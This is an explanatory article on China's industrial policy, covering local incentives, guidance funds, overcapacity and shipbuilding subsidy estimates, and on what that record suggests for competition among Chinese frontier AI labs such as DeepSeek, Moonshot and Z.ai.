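# What China's industrial policy track record predicts about its frontier AI competition

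## What is Chinese industrial policy, and which AI labs does the question concern?

Industrial policy is government action meant to enlarge or upgrade chosen industries, through subsidies, cheap credit, land, tax breaks, state investment or protection. China has used it for about two decades in shipbuilding, solar panels, electric cars and computer chips, and now uses it in artificial intelligence. The results have varied a great deal. The same system of national plans, local subsidies and state funds helped to produce the world's leading electric-car makers and also paid for chip factories that their builders abandoned before making any chips. The question is which of these outcomes better predicts how the companies that build China's most capable AI models will fare.

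China's leaders seem to consider electric cars the more representative case. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a study that the research firm Rhodium Group prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that they regard past policies as largely successful and intend to extend them, though they know the country still depends on foreign suppliers for some high-tech inputs. The Chamber represents American companies, many of which compete with Chinese ones. Its preface to the study is a warning, but it still lists high-end chips, advanced aerospace and biomedicine as fields where Chinese firms have not caught up.

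### Who sets priorities, who builds and who pays

The central government sets priorities through five-year plans for the whole economy and narrower documents issued in between, such as Made in China 2025, a 2015 programme for advanced manufacturing. Word counts are a crude measure of priority, but Rhodium Group found four mentions of AI in the five-year plan issued in 2016, six in the next one and 52 in the plan of March 2026.

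In *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978-2020* (2021), the economist Barry Naughton counts only interventions that commit real resources to chosen sectors as industrial policy. This excludes plans that the government had no means to carry out. In the 1990s, for example, Chinese planners called for three state-owned companies to dominate car production, but they had no money or other means to bring this about, and the industry developed quite differently. By this definition, China had no industrial policy until 2006, and has had it on an unprecedented scale since about 2010.

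Provinces and cities carry out most industrial policy, partly because their officials earn promotion by showing results in industries the central government has named. Local governments issued two policies with AI in the title in 2016 and 584 in 2025, by Rhodium Group's count. Cities commonly offer computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting data-centre time. According to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in the summer 2026 issue of American Affairs, vouchers typically cover 30 to 60% of the cost of training a model. Cities can compete by offering larger vouchers. A standard one is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million.

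Much of the money comes from state banks and state funds. The central bank lends to commercial banks at low interest rates on condition that they lend to favoured types of companies. Its quota for technology lending grew from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion yuan (about $165 billion) by early 2026. Governments also create guidance funds, which use public money to attract private money and invest both in favoured industries. The national fund for AI began with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). Provinces that want national capital usually have to commit some of their own, which helps turn a national priority into many local ones.

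President Xi Jinping complained about the result in July 2025. He said local officials kept proposing the same few things, such as AI, computing power and new energy vehicles (the official term for electric and plug-in hybrid cars). "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked.

Naughton would not count most local governments' efforts as industrial policy. China has tens of thousands of local governments, and in his view they compete for revenue much as firms do, without collectively steering the economy towards particular sectors. He makes an exception for large cities such as Beijing and Shanghai that pick promising industries and promote local champions. Whether to count local governments matters less for AI than it might for steel or cement, because the AI labs cluster in a few rich cities that fit his exception well.

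### The instruments

China's main industrial policy instruments include cash subsidies, tax benefits, subsidised credit and subsidised land. In *Industrial Policy in China*, International Monetary Fund economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) tried to measure these four using companies' accounts and the land registry. In a column that NewsDay reprinted, they add trade and regulatory barriers and state coordination of industries. State shareholding is another instrument.

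A cash subsidy is a grant, such as the 1 million yuan that Hangzhou pays a company for making its AI model open source. Grants are so common that receiving one is weak evidence that the state has singled a company out. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* cites research finding that more than 98% of the companies listed on mainland exchanges received subsidies in 2020. A tax break leaves money with a company or its customers. The exemption of new energy vehicles from purchase tax, for example, cost the state about 192 billion yuan in 2025. Cheap credit is a loan on better terms than the borrower's risk would justify. For example, a bank can lend to a chip designer at a low rate because the central bank lends cheaply to the bank.

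Cities can offer companies cheap land because they control building sites. A city that sells a carmaker a plot at half its market value in effect pays for part of the factory. State equity means a public body buys shares in a company, as when a guidance fund takes a stake in a battery start-up. Protection shields domestic producers from foreign ones through tariffs or rules about what public bodies may buy. Guidelines in force since January 2026 give domestic products, including software, preference in public procurement.

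These instruments affect an industry in different ways. Entry subsidies, such as start-up capital and land below market price, make it cheaper to start a company, so they tend to increase the number of producers. A tax exemption for buyers increases demand for companies already selling. An industry that receives large entry subsidies but little extra demand is likely to end up with too many factories.

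### Three routes to a low price

Overcapacity is a lasting ability to produce much more than customers will buy at a price that covers costs. Prices can fall for at least three reasons, so low prices alone don't establish overcapacity, though people often infer it from them.

Suppose five identical companies make solar panels, each with a factory that can produce 30 million panels a year. Materials, power and wages cost 60 yuan per panel. Each factory also costs 900 million yuan a year whether or not it runs, which adds 30 yuan per panel at full capacity. Each panel then costs 90 yuan to make and sells for 100. Now suppose the price drops to 75 yuan.

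| Reason for the lower price | Panels made per factory | Cost per panel | Profit per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling costs: a better process cuts materials, power and wages to 35 yuan | 30 million | 65 yuan | 10 yuan |
| Excess capacity: buyers want 100 million panels and the five factories can make 150 million | 20 million | 105 yuan | −30 yuan |
| Selling at a loss: the makers give up profit to win customers | 30 million | 90 yuan | −15 yuan |

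The price is the same in every row, but makers lose the most when there is excess capacity. They still have reason to keep producing, because each panel sold at 75 yuan brings in 15 yuan more than its materials, power and wages cost. A running factory loses 600 million yuan a year and a closed one loses 900 million, so overcapacity can last for years without anyone shutting down. Selling at a loss lasts as long as investors or a richer parent company will fund it, while a price based on lower costs can last indefinitely.

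In a price war, rivals keep cutting prices in response to each other until many sell near or below cost. Companies with idle factories often start one, but a company with full order books and patient investors can too. Involution (*neijuan*) is the Chinese name for competition in which all the competitors spend more effort and money and none of them gains. It covers more than prices: if five panel makers all double their advertising and their engineers' hours, and each still sells a fifth of the panels, that is involution even if prices stay the same. Customers may still gain a good deal, so thin profits alone do not prove that the money was wasted. Since 2024 the central government has run an anti-involution campaign against below-cost pricing and duplicated investment.

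### The labs and what they sell

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A frontier AI lab ("lab") is a company that trains such models. The leading American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has many more contenders. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of companies with competitive models.

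Most of them release open weights, which means they publish the numbers a model learned in training (its weights, or parameters) so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A lab cannot recall weights once it has released them. Labs also sell access to models on their own computers, charging a token price for each million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads or writes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). Gordon's explanation combines two of the routes in the table. Chinese labs have lower costs, because their electricity is cheaper and a chip shortage forces them to program efficiently, and they also accept thin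 margins to win market share.

The question mainly concerns five start-ups. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and became famous in early 2025 with V3 and R1, models that matched American ones on what the company described as a tiny budget. According to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, it raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026 from private technology companies and state-backed institutions.

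Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with about three trillion parameters, was the largest open model released by then. The company has reportedly filed to go public in Hong Kong (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing*, 2026).

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began as a spin-out from Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and at times investors valued it at more than 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($128 billion), although its 2025 revenue was $106 million. Its shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which suggests that one of these labs can quickly overtake another.

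MiniMax, which makes both language and video models, listed in the same month and earns most of its revenue abroad. StepFun is the least known of the five outside China. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded it in 2023 to put models into phones, cars and other devices. Its 2025 revenue was nearly 500 million yuan (about $70 million), according to iFeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). StepFun halted its Hong Kong listing after investigators opened a corruption case on 24 November 2026 against Chen Jining, the Shanghai party chief who had championed it, according to *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a Reuters story.

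Three large internet companies develop AI models alongside their main businesses. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, develops the Qwen models through its cloud subsidiary. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan, much of it in data centres, in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), a Bank of Finland bulletin. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Seedance video generator and Doubao, one of China's most used chatbots. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has its own models and is one of DeepSeek's main investors.

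The start-ups have no such businesses to support them. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion in August 2026, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) notes that Baichuan and 01.AI, once counted among China's six most promising AI start-ups, have stopped competing in general-purpose models. More companies have entered than have left, including the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi, whose models are among the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to models.

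### What past industries can predict

Shipbuilding, solar panels, electric cars and chips are a useful comparison group for AI only to the extent that they resemble it. The group is also small, and it provides fewer than four independent trials because the industries share the same banks, many of the same city governments and much of the same period.

Even the results of past policies are hard to assess. Naughton separates what a policy cost, how far it changed the make-up of the economy, and whether the change was worth the cost. The cost is hard to add up because so many instruments overlap. The change is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe how an industry would have grown without help, and sensible planners choose industries that private investors would have liked anyway. Economists still disagree about industrial policy in Japan and South Korea, decades after it ended and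 with better data. Naughton wrote in 2021 that hardly any case study claimed a conspicuous success for a particular Chinese policy. The later rise of the electric-car makers makes that judgement look dated, though nobody can observe how they would have grown without help either.

So the record can suggest a pattern for a whole industry, such as many entrants, thin margins and a few large survivors that may do very well. It is a poor guide to which companies will survive or when the others will fail, and it cannot show whether the public money was well spent.

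Rhodium Group sees China's AI policy as a close copy of its policy for other frontier technologies, with subsidies for producers and state customers to create demand. AI also resembles electric cars in its many entrants and low prices. But a carmaker needs a new battery for every car it sells, while anyone can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so a lab's equivalent of a factory is the computing power it uses to train and run models. In this respect AI is more like chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI processors, much as Chinese chipmakers have had to do without the best foreign tools. Meituan's claim to have trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese processors suggests that dependence on foreign processors is weakening, at least for companies that can afford to work around it.

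## Why do local governments all build the same industries?

A city that builds a factory in a favoured industry gets most of the benefit, while state banks and later officials bear much of the cost. Cities therefore keep building these factories even when the country already has too many.

### What an official gains from a factory

Below the central government, China has 31 provincial-level governments, 333 prefectures (usually a large city with the towns around it) and 2,853 counties. The Communist Party appoints their leaders and, Xie (2025) argues in *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China*, judges them partly against their peers. A mayor whose city attracts 10 billion yuan of investment looks less successful if a neighboring city attracts 20 billion. According to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, leaders also change posts every three to five years, so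 they prefer projects that show results before they leave.

Local officials know which projects will impress because the central government publishes lists of the industries it favours. A recent list from the industry ministry, reported in Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 27)* (2026), covers "emerging pillar industries" such as chips, aerospace, biomedicine and smart robots, and "future industries" such as quantum technology, hydrogen, 6G and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot's). Xie writes that under Xi Jinping, growth alone is no longer enough. Officials must also put resources into the industries he favours, and those who do so halfheartedly risk an anti-corruption investigation.

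A factory also brings in tax. Value-added tax, China's largest source of tax revenue, raised 6.67 trillion yuan ($936 billion) in 2024. The authorities collect it where companies make goods, not where customers buy them (Wang Keju, 2025, *Taxation shift eyes unified national mkt*), so a city with a car factory gets more from the tax than a city with many car buyers.

Local governments bargain for this revenue by offering carmakers cheap land and subsidies in return for commitments on output and tax, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Dunya News. One person told Reuters that when Beijing declares an industry strategic, "every provincial governor wants the car factory". A company that has committed to an output level has a reason to keep producing even when it can't sell at a profit.

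If a factory fails, the official who approved it may lose little, because state banks provide much of the credit and the next official inherits the debt. In *The Mandarin Model of Growth*, Song and Xiong (2024) mathematically model the trade-off between growth now and debt in the next period. One governor's borrowing can also make the others look worse, so they borrow more too, a pattern described in a VoxChina summary as a "rat race". In the model, career incentives account for about half of China's growth before 2008. Song and Xiong find that these incentives help when local governments face strict debt limits, but lead to excessive borrowing and crowd out private investment when the limits loosen.

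### Does growth really win promotion?

Much of this assumes that officials who deliver growth get promoted. Researchers have tested that idea for two decades and found only weak evidence for it, except at the lowest of the three levels.

The best-known support is *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which studied top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's whole term mattered more than performance in any one year.

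Later studies disagree about whether economic performance affects promotion. *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (Pang, Keng and Zhang, 2023) lists ten tests, including Li and Zhou's. Three found a significant effect, five found no significant effect, and two found a significant effect only among county leaders. One of the five covered provincial leaders in almost the same years as Li and Zhou.

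In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), the economist Michael Wiebe reran the main studies of prefecture leaders. He attributes their positive results to data errors and to statistical choices, and argues that the results would not hold under other reasonable choices. Pang and colleagues point out that he lacked the original data, so these were not strict replications.

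Personal connections may matter more for promotion than economic performance. *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim) found a stronger link between growth and promotion among provincial leaders who had once worked with top politicians. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) used data on provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found that such ties improved an official's chances, but economic performance did not. It also reports that in the party's assessments of officials, achievement at work is in practice one of five headings, growth is a small part of the total, and the final rating depends on the opinions of superiors, colleagues and subordinates.

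Pang and colleagues also tested whether competition for promotion affects what city leaders do, which is more relevant to factory building than whom the party promotes. If it does, the number of openings and a leader's own chance of winning one should affect how much leaders spend and borrow. They found no significant effect of either on budgets or borrowing from 2000 to 2015.

There is better evidence that the party rewards obedience. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through millions of government documents. Until 2013, officials who introduced new local policies were about 8% more likely to be promoted. After that, the advantage disappeared, and officials who carried out central policies faster and more completely gained a similar one, according to *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, a summary of the work by the Stanford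 research centre SCCEI. A typical central policy reached about 10 prefectures before 2013 and nearly 30 afterwards. That is still less than a tenth of all prefectures, so most officials ignore or postpone most of what Beijing proposes.

An official who gains by complying will build the industries the central government names, whether or not growth helps anyone's career. The need for tax revenue can also motivate local governments when growth doesn't lead to promotion. Wiebe raises the possibility that they pursued growth to replace revenue lost in a 1994 tax reform. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) compared provincial policies with the 2017 national AI plan and found that provinces mainly wanted to develop their own economies and did not share the central government's security ambitions.

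### Ten provinces and ten factories

An example with invented numbers shows how sensible local decisions can add up to a glut. Suppose Chinese customers want 100,000 robots a year, and each of ten provinces considers building a factory that can make 20,000. Each factory costs 5 billion yuan, of which the province provides 1 billion in land and grants and a state bank lends the rest. Customers divide their orders evenly among the factories, and the host province gains 50,000 yuan in tax and wages for each robot made there.

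| Factories in the country | Robots each one makes a year | Share of capacity in use | Yearly gain to each host province |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 100% | 1 billion yuan |
| 6 | 16,667 | 83% | 833 million yuan |
| 9 | 11,111 | 56% | 556 million yuan |
| 10 | 10,000 | 50% | 500 million yuan |

Five factories can meet all the demand, but a province that sees nine already built still gains by building a tenth. The factory brings in 500 million yuan a year that would otherwise go elsewhere or not exist, so the province earns 1.5 billion in three years on an outlay of 1 billion, possibly before the governor moves on. The country gets no more robots, because every order the tenth factory wins is one that the other nine lose. Once all ten are running, capacity is twice demand and the country has spent 25 billion yuan on factories it did not need.

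Suppose a factory has to make 15,000 robots a year to repay its loan. All ten factories fall short, and five would have to close for the rest to run at full capacity. A province that closes its factory loses 500 million yuan a year, and its bank has to admit that the loan has gone bad, while the other nine factories each sell another 1,111 robots. Each province therefore wants another to close its factory first, and its governor loses little by waiting as long as the bank keeps extending the loan.

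In reality, customers favour better and cheaper robots instead of dividing their orders evenly, which ought to drive out the weakest factories. Local governments can slow this down by steering business to their own companies. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of a study of 768,000 industrial policy documents by Fang, Li and Lu, links the similarity of cities' policies to companies' growing tendency to trade within their own area. Demand isn't fixed either, since exports can absorb part of the surplus, and each province can hope that they will.

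### How public money reaches a company

Guidance funds add to the crowding because public money passes through several stages before it reaches a company, and the people managing it at each stage want results soon. Leia Wang, who interviewed investors in China, gives the example of a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) national venture capital fund that the planning agency and the finance ministry launched in 2025. The national fund puts money into three regional funds and does not usually pick companies itself. The regional funds cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, and each has registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan. They put money into smaller funds, typically run by private venture capital managers, who buy shares in start-ups. The government delegates partly to use the managers' expertise, and it hopes to raise a trillion yuan in regional and private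 capital over the national fund's lifetime.

When local officials fund a company, they commonly require it to bring money back to the local economy in some form, a condition known as *fantou* (reinvestment). A start-up funded by several cities might open an office or workshop in each. This suits the officials, but companies often put off longer-term work to meet these requirements.

Private managers protect themselves with a buy-back clause. Suppose a start-up accepts 100 million yuan and promises to list on a stock exchange within four years. If it misses the deadline, it has to buy the shares back with interest, for about 136 million yuan at 8% a year. According to Leia Wang, more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain such a clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is also personally liable. Investors have started to enforce the clauses aggressively, and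 founders who can't pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Under guidance from China's highest court, investors have only six months after a missed target to use this right, so most can't be patient.

A national fund may last 15 to 20 years, but the local official who helps direct its money expects to move within five, and private Chinese funds have shorter lives than Western ones. As a result, a company that receives the money often has just three to five years to show a return. This favours companies that investors will want to buy soon, usually those in an industry the government has just named. Fund managers have little choice about following the government, since state bodies supplied 82% of the new money in Chinese venture funds in 2024.

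By the end of 2024, investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in registered capital to 2,178 guidance funds, including some that finance ordinary infrastructure. Without the infrastructure funds, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan, well short of the remaining funds' target of 10.39 trillion. Both totals include money that investors had promised but not yet paid, so they overstate what companies have received. The national chip fund follows a similar model but has its own money.

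### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are the clearest current example. The industry ministry described them as a potentially disruptive technology in guidelines issued in November 2023, and provinces and cities soon published their own plans and set up funds. Start-ups in embodied AI raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025. Within two years of the guidelines, China had more than 150 humanoid robot makers by Leia Wang's count, while Xie counted more than 60 in October 2025. They probably define a manufacturer differently, but even the lower count is high for a product with few regular buyers.

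Unitree, a Hangzhou company founded in 2016, attracted little attention for years. After the guidelines came out, it quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from investors including Shenzhen's state venture fund and Meituan. Funds from Beijing and Shanghai later bought shares too, so several cities that want their own robot industries now own part of a Hangzhou company. Unitree has since applied to list at a valuation of 42 billion yuan ($6.2 billion).

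Some local governments support parts of the robotics industry other than manufacturing. In July 2026 Shanghai offered up to 10 million yuan for projects that put embodied AI robots to work in factories, according to China Electronics News (2026). Guizhou, a poorer inland province, started paying to collect data for training robots. An official there said the country had 500,000 hours of suitable data and needed tens of millions. Shanghai's grant increases demand and Guizhou's money pays for data that robot makers lack, so neither adds to the glut as another robot factory would. Xie reports that Chinese commentators already warn that capacity exceeds demand. The number of companies and the money they have raised are consistent with that, but do not measure how many factories are idle.

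### The case for the system

Defenders of the system can argue that nobody knows in advance which city will be good at making robots, so it helps if many try. Cities can also start building without waiting for a national agreement. Findings by Luo and colleagues support this case for local experiment. Local governments originated 82% of the policies they carried out. Top-down industrial policies fitted existing supply chains and earlier private investment 18 to 22% less well than those local governments pursued without central involvement. For example, central directives led to wind farms in provinces with little wind.

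Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, is the usual example of a city that chose well. It backed the display maker BOE in 2008 and the electric-car maker NIO in 2020, when NIO was short of cash, and now specialises in both industries. Output of Anhui's high-tech manufacturers rose 44.6% in the year to the first half of 2026, according to People's Daily's *East China's Anhui eyes on strategic planning to foster future industries* (2026). This state media report credits provincial planning with preventing duplication.

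Hefei is famous because its investments paid off, so it is a poor guide to the average city. Fang, Li and Lu found that cities which copied early movers tended to attract smaller and less productive companies, with lower revenues and profits. But it can be hard to tell a good investment from a copy while the factory is being built. Xie cites Anhui as an example of excess because the largely agricultural province imported as much chipmaking equipment in the first half of 2025 as Jiangsu, a coastal manufacturing centre. But Anhui is also home to ChangXin Memory Technologies, one of China's main memory-chip makers, and a successful chip industry would need to import equipment too.

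Xie agrees that the system produces winners. Companies that survive the competition at home learn to expand quickly and operate on thin margins, and China now makes 76% of the world's lithium-ion batteries and 57% of its commercial ships. Xie concludes that Beijing has little reason to correct anything beyond the worst excesses.

The argument for local experimentation fits the years before 2013 better than the present. Provinces that choose from the same central list experiment with fewer industries, and the party no longer rewards officials who try something new.

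### Attempts at restraint

Xi complained in July 2025 that provinces kept proposing AI, computing power and electric cars. His complaint led to a more specific warning a month later, when Zhang Kailin, an official at the planning agency, promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI and told provinces to build on their own strengths, as Fortune reported. *China doubles down on AI* (Nurmamat, 2025) reports that at the same briefing the agency said it would keep issuing vouchers for computing power and test consumer subsidies for AI products. The government had also just set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI-powered devices by 2027. A provincial governor could reasonably conclude that having an AI industry was safer than not having one.

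The provinces' new five-year plans suggest that most provinces intend to build the same parts of the AI industry. The plans mention AI more than 1,400 times, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). Of the 31 provinces, 27 plan to develop high-quality datasets and 23 plan to build or improve computing infrastructure. Nine support general-purpose models, the product that the frontier labs make. The newspaper emphasises the differences between the plans, such as Ningxia's interest in datasets for its wine industry and Henan's in AI for its tourist sites.

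In August 2026 the Economic Daily, a party-backed newspaper, published a survey of the provinces' plans for future industries. Almost every province had chosen hydrogen, 29 had chosen biomanufacturing and more than 20 embodied AI, according to MLex's *China warns against duplication as provinces race into future industries* (2026). About half had chosen quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. The newspaper presented this overlap as a problem, but later that month the industry ministry published its own list of future industries that included all six.

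Xie predicted much of this in October 2025, arguing that crackdowns only suppress overcapacity temporarily or move it to new industries, because they don't change officials' incentives. The 2026 plans fit that prediction, although some of the projects may never go ahead.

Two measures would change local governments' incentives. The government's 2026 work report forbids local authorities to offer unofficial tax breaks and subsidies, according to China Briefing's *Tax Incentives for Foreign Invested Enterprises*. If Beijing enforces the ban, it would limit what they can offer to attract a factory. The second measure would collect value-added tax where people buy goods, a change that economists widely expect between 2026 and 2030, according to Wang and Liu (2025). A province could then earn tax from the robots its residents buy even if it has no robot factory.

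## What did the subsidies buy, as far as economists can measure it?

China's subsidies have raised output much more than profits or productivity. The size of that gap depends on the type of subsidy, and the best evidence on this comes from shipbuilding. Economists' estimates of how much China spends range from under 2% of GDP a year to more than 4%.

### How much does China spend?

The low estimate comes from *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation. It puts China's industrial policy spending in 2019 at no less than 1.71 trillion yuan ($248 billion), or 1.73% of GDP. South Korea came second among the eight economies compared, with less than half that share. The US State Department funded the study, but the study's methods tend to produce a low figure for China.

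Cheap credit was the largest item, at 509 billion yuan. Chinese banks don't disclose which loans serve a policy goal, so DiPippo and colleagues estimated this subsidy mainly from the gap in interest rates between state-owned and private companies. State-owned companies pay about 1.4 percentage points less on bonds and 0.5 points less on bank loans. Cash subsidies came to 437 billion yuan and cheap land to 206 billion. The total leaves out government purchasing, which may be the largest omission, and cash subsidies to unlisted private companies.

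Garcia-Macia and colleagues at the IMF estimate subsidies at about 4% of GDP a year, and at 4.4% for 2023. They cover both private and state-owned companies in favoured sectors, and find that tax benefits make up a growing share. Most of the gap between their estimate and the one in *Red Ink* probably reflects what each counts rather than growth in spending, since the *Red Ink* figure fell from 1.89% of GDP in 2017 to 1.73% in 2019. The estimates also depend heavily on the data available. *Red Ink* puts land subsidies at 0.21% of GDP, while earlier IMF work, using records that are no longer available, found more than 1% for 2010 to 2015.

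Much of the money China spends on subsidies stays with Chinese companies, workers and customers, so spending 4% of GDP on them does not make the country 4% poorer. The economy loses when a subsidy moves people and machines to businesses where they produce less. Suppose a worker adds 100,000 yuan of value a year in a furniture factory and 80,000 in a steel mill. If a subsidy lets the mill match the factory's wage, each worker who moves there costs the economy 20,000 yuan a year. A barrier can instead keep an industry too small, for example if licensing rules keep companies out of one where the same worker would add 130,000 yuan.

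Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated the effects of industrial policies across a broad sample, using a model of how companies respond to them. Subsidies tended to make companies produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers tended to make them produce too little. Together, these policies lowered China's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2%. This average for the whole economy doesn't show which subsidies did the harm, or whether the later benefits of supporting a particular industry exceeded the cost.

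### How to find a hidden subsidy

China built less than 10% of the world's ships in 2000 and took more than half of new orders by 2009. The five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry. Twelve provinces gave it similar status in their own plans, and sixteen did so in the next round.

Nobody published what China's shipbuilding subsidies cost, so *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) inferred it from how shipyards behaved between 1998 and 2014. An earlier article by the same economists, *Industrial Policy* (2024), explains the method with a simplified model. Each additional ship costs a yard more to build than the last, because the yard runs short of space and skilled workers. The yard keeps taking orders until the next ship would cost more to build than it sells for.

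Suppose a yard's first ship of the year costs 50 million yuan to build, its second 60 million, and so on. At a price of 100 million, it builds six. In 2006 the price is still 100 million, but the yard starts building eight ships a year, and the eighth costs 120 million. If nothing else has changed, someone must be giving the yard 20 million yuan a ship. If the price is *P* and the last ship built, the *q*th, costs *a* + *bq*, the hidden subsidy per ship is *s* = *a* + *bq* − *P*, which here is 40 + (10 × 8) − 100 = 20.

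The estimated cost reduction for 2006 to 2008 was 14 to 18% of the average ship price. Japanese and South Korean yards showed no similar change in 2006, which is evidence against better technology as the cause. The result also held for Chinese yards that existed before 2001, so newer, more modern yards don't explain it.

The same reasoning applies to opening and expanding a yard. Investors open a yard if they expect its lifetime profit to exceed the cost of entry. When far more yards open than expected profits can explain, entry must have become cheaper. Barwick and colleagues estimate that between 2006 and 2008 subsidies covered 51 to 64% of the cost of entry, depending on the province, and 27% of the basic cost of new investment, rising to 46% from 2009.

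These estimates come from a simplified model, which assumes that yards expected government policy to last forever and that each yard kept building the same types of ship. Japanese and South Korean yards can change their output in the model, but cannot open, close or expand. The model also leaves out the rest of the economy. The entry estimate deserves the most caution, because there were no company-level data on entry outside China to compare it with. It relies on a before-and-after comparison within China during a worldwide shipping boom, although the model allows for ship prices. Some of the estimated subsidy was faster licensing, which cost the government little.

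### What 624 billion yuan bought

Barwick and colleagues estimate that total support from 2006 to 2013 was 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) in 2000 prices, or 46% of the industry's revenue over the period. Entry subsidies made up 431 billion yuan, production subsidies 156 billion and investment subsidies 37 billion.

The support made the industry much larger. In the model, subsidies raised the number of Chinese shipyards that opened from 64 to 143, an increase of about 120%. They also raised investment by about 140%, from 33 billion yuan to 80 billion. China's share of the world market was 42% higher than it would have been without them.

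Most of this growth came at the expense of Japan and South Korea, which would otherwise have built seven of every ten additional ships that China built. Their yards lost 144 billion yuan in profit. The extra supply also reduced ship prices, by as much as 17% for bulk carriers (which transport loose cargo such as ore and grain) after 2009. Shipowners around the world gained 290 billion yuan from lower prices, but Chinese owners placed less than a tenth of orders, so most of that benefit went abroad.

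Each 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipyards. If the yards had kept the money and changed nothing, the figure would have been 100. Including the gains to Chinese shipowners raises the total from 18 yuan to 24. The calculation runs to 2050 and assumes that production and investment subsidies continue until then, so it is partly a forecast.

Barwick and colleagues then simulated each kind of subsidy by itself.

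| Subsidy | Added lifetime profit per 100 yuan | Added revenue per 100 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Investment only (such as cheap long-term loans) | 74 yuan | 153 yuan |
| Production only (such as cheap steel and export credit) | 50 yuan | 153 yuan |
| Entry only (such as cheap coastal land) | 32 yuan | 66 yuan |
| All three together | 18 yuan | 72 yuan |

### Why entry subsidies did worst

Efficient yards would often have opened without help, so entry subsidies mostly influence investors whose yards would otherwise lose money. Dividing 431 billion yuan by the 79 additional yards gives about 5.5 billion per yard, while the study values a typical yard at only 3 to 4 billion.

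Production and investment subsidies went to more efficient shipyards than entry subsidies did, because they grew with a yard's output or investment. Yards that were more efficient than average received 82% of production subsidies and 68% of investment subsidies, but only 49% of entry subsidies. Larger order books and more equipment also lowered a yard's later costs, while entry subsidies did not.

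The newer yards were idle more often than those from before 2005 and were less likely to invest. An idle yard still had to pay about 15 million yuan a quarter for land, maintenance and managers. Many stayed open anyway, hoping orders would return. Production and investment subsidies made this easier, which helps explain why the three subsidies together did worse than any one of them alone. By 2020 the number of active Chinese yards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak.

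South Korea and Japan built their shipbuilding industries around a few large conglomerates, but China's support produced many small companies. Barwick and colleagues note the same pattern in China's steel, solar panel and car industries.

### Bad timing and a better list

China paid out about 90% of the subsidy money between 2006 and 2008, when ship prices were near their peak. Barwick and colleagues simulated spending the same amount on production and investment subsidies either in the boom or in the slump that followed. Each 100 yuan of subsidy added 38 yuan of lifetime profit in the boom and 70 yuan in the slump. Yards are nearly full in a boom, so building more means paying for overtime, rushed expansion and the least efficient producers. In a slump, the same money brings idle docks back into use, and fewer weak yards are left to claim it.

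The government changed its policy after the financial crisis. It stopped accepting applications for new yards in 2009, and in 2013 it set industry standards that yards had to meet to get priority for subsidies and bank loans. The first "white list" of approved yards, in 2014, included 60.

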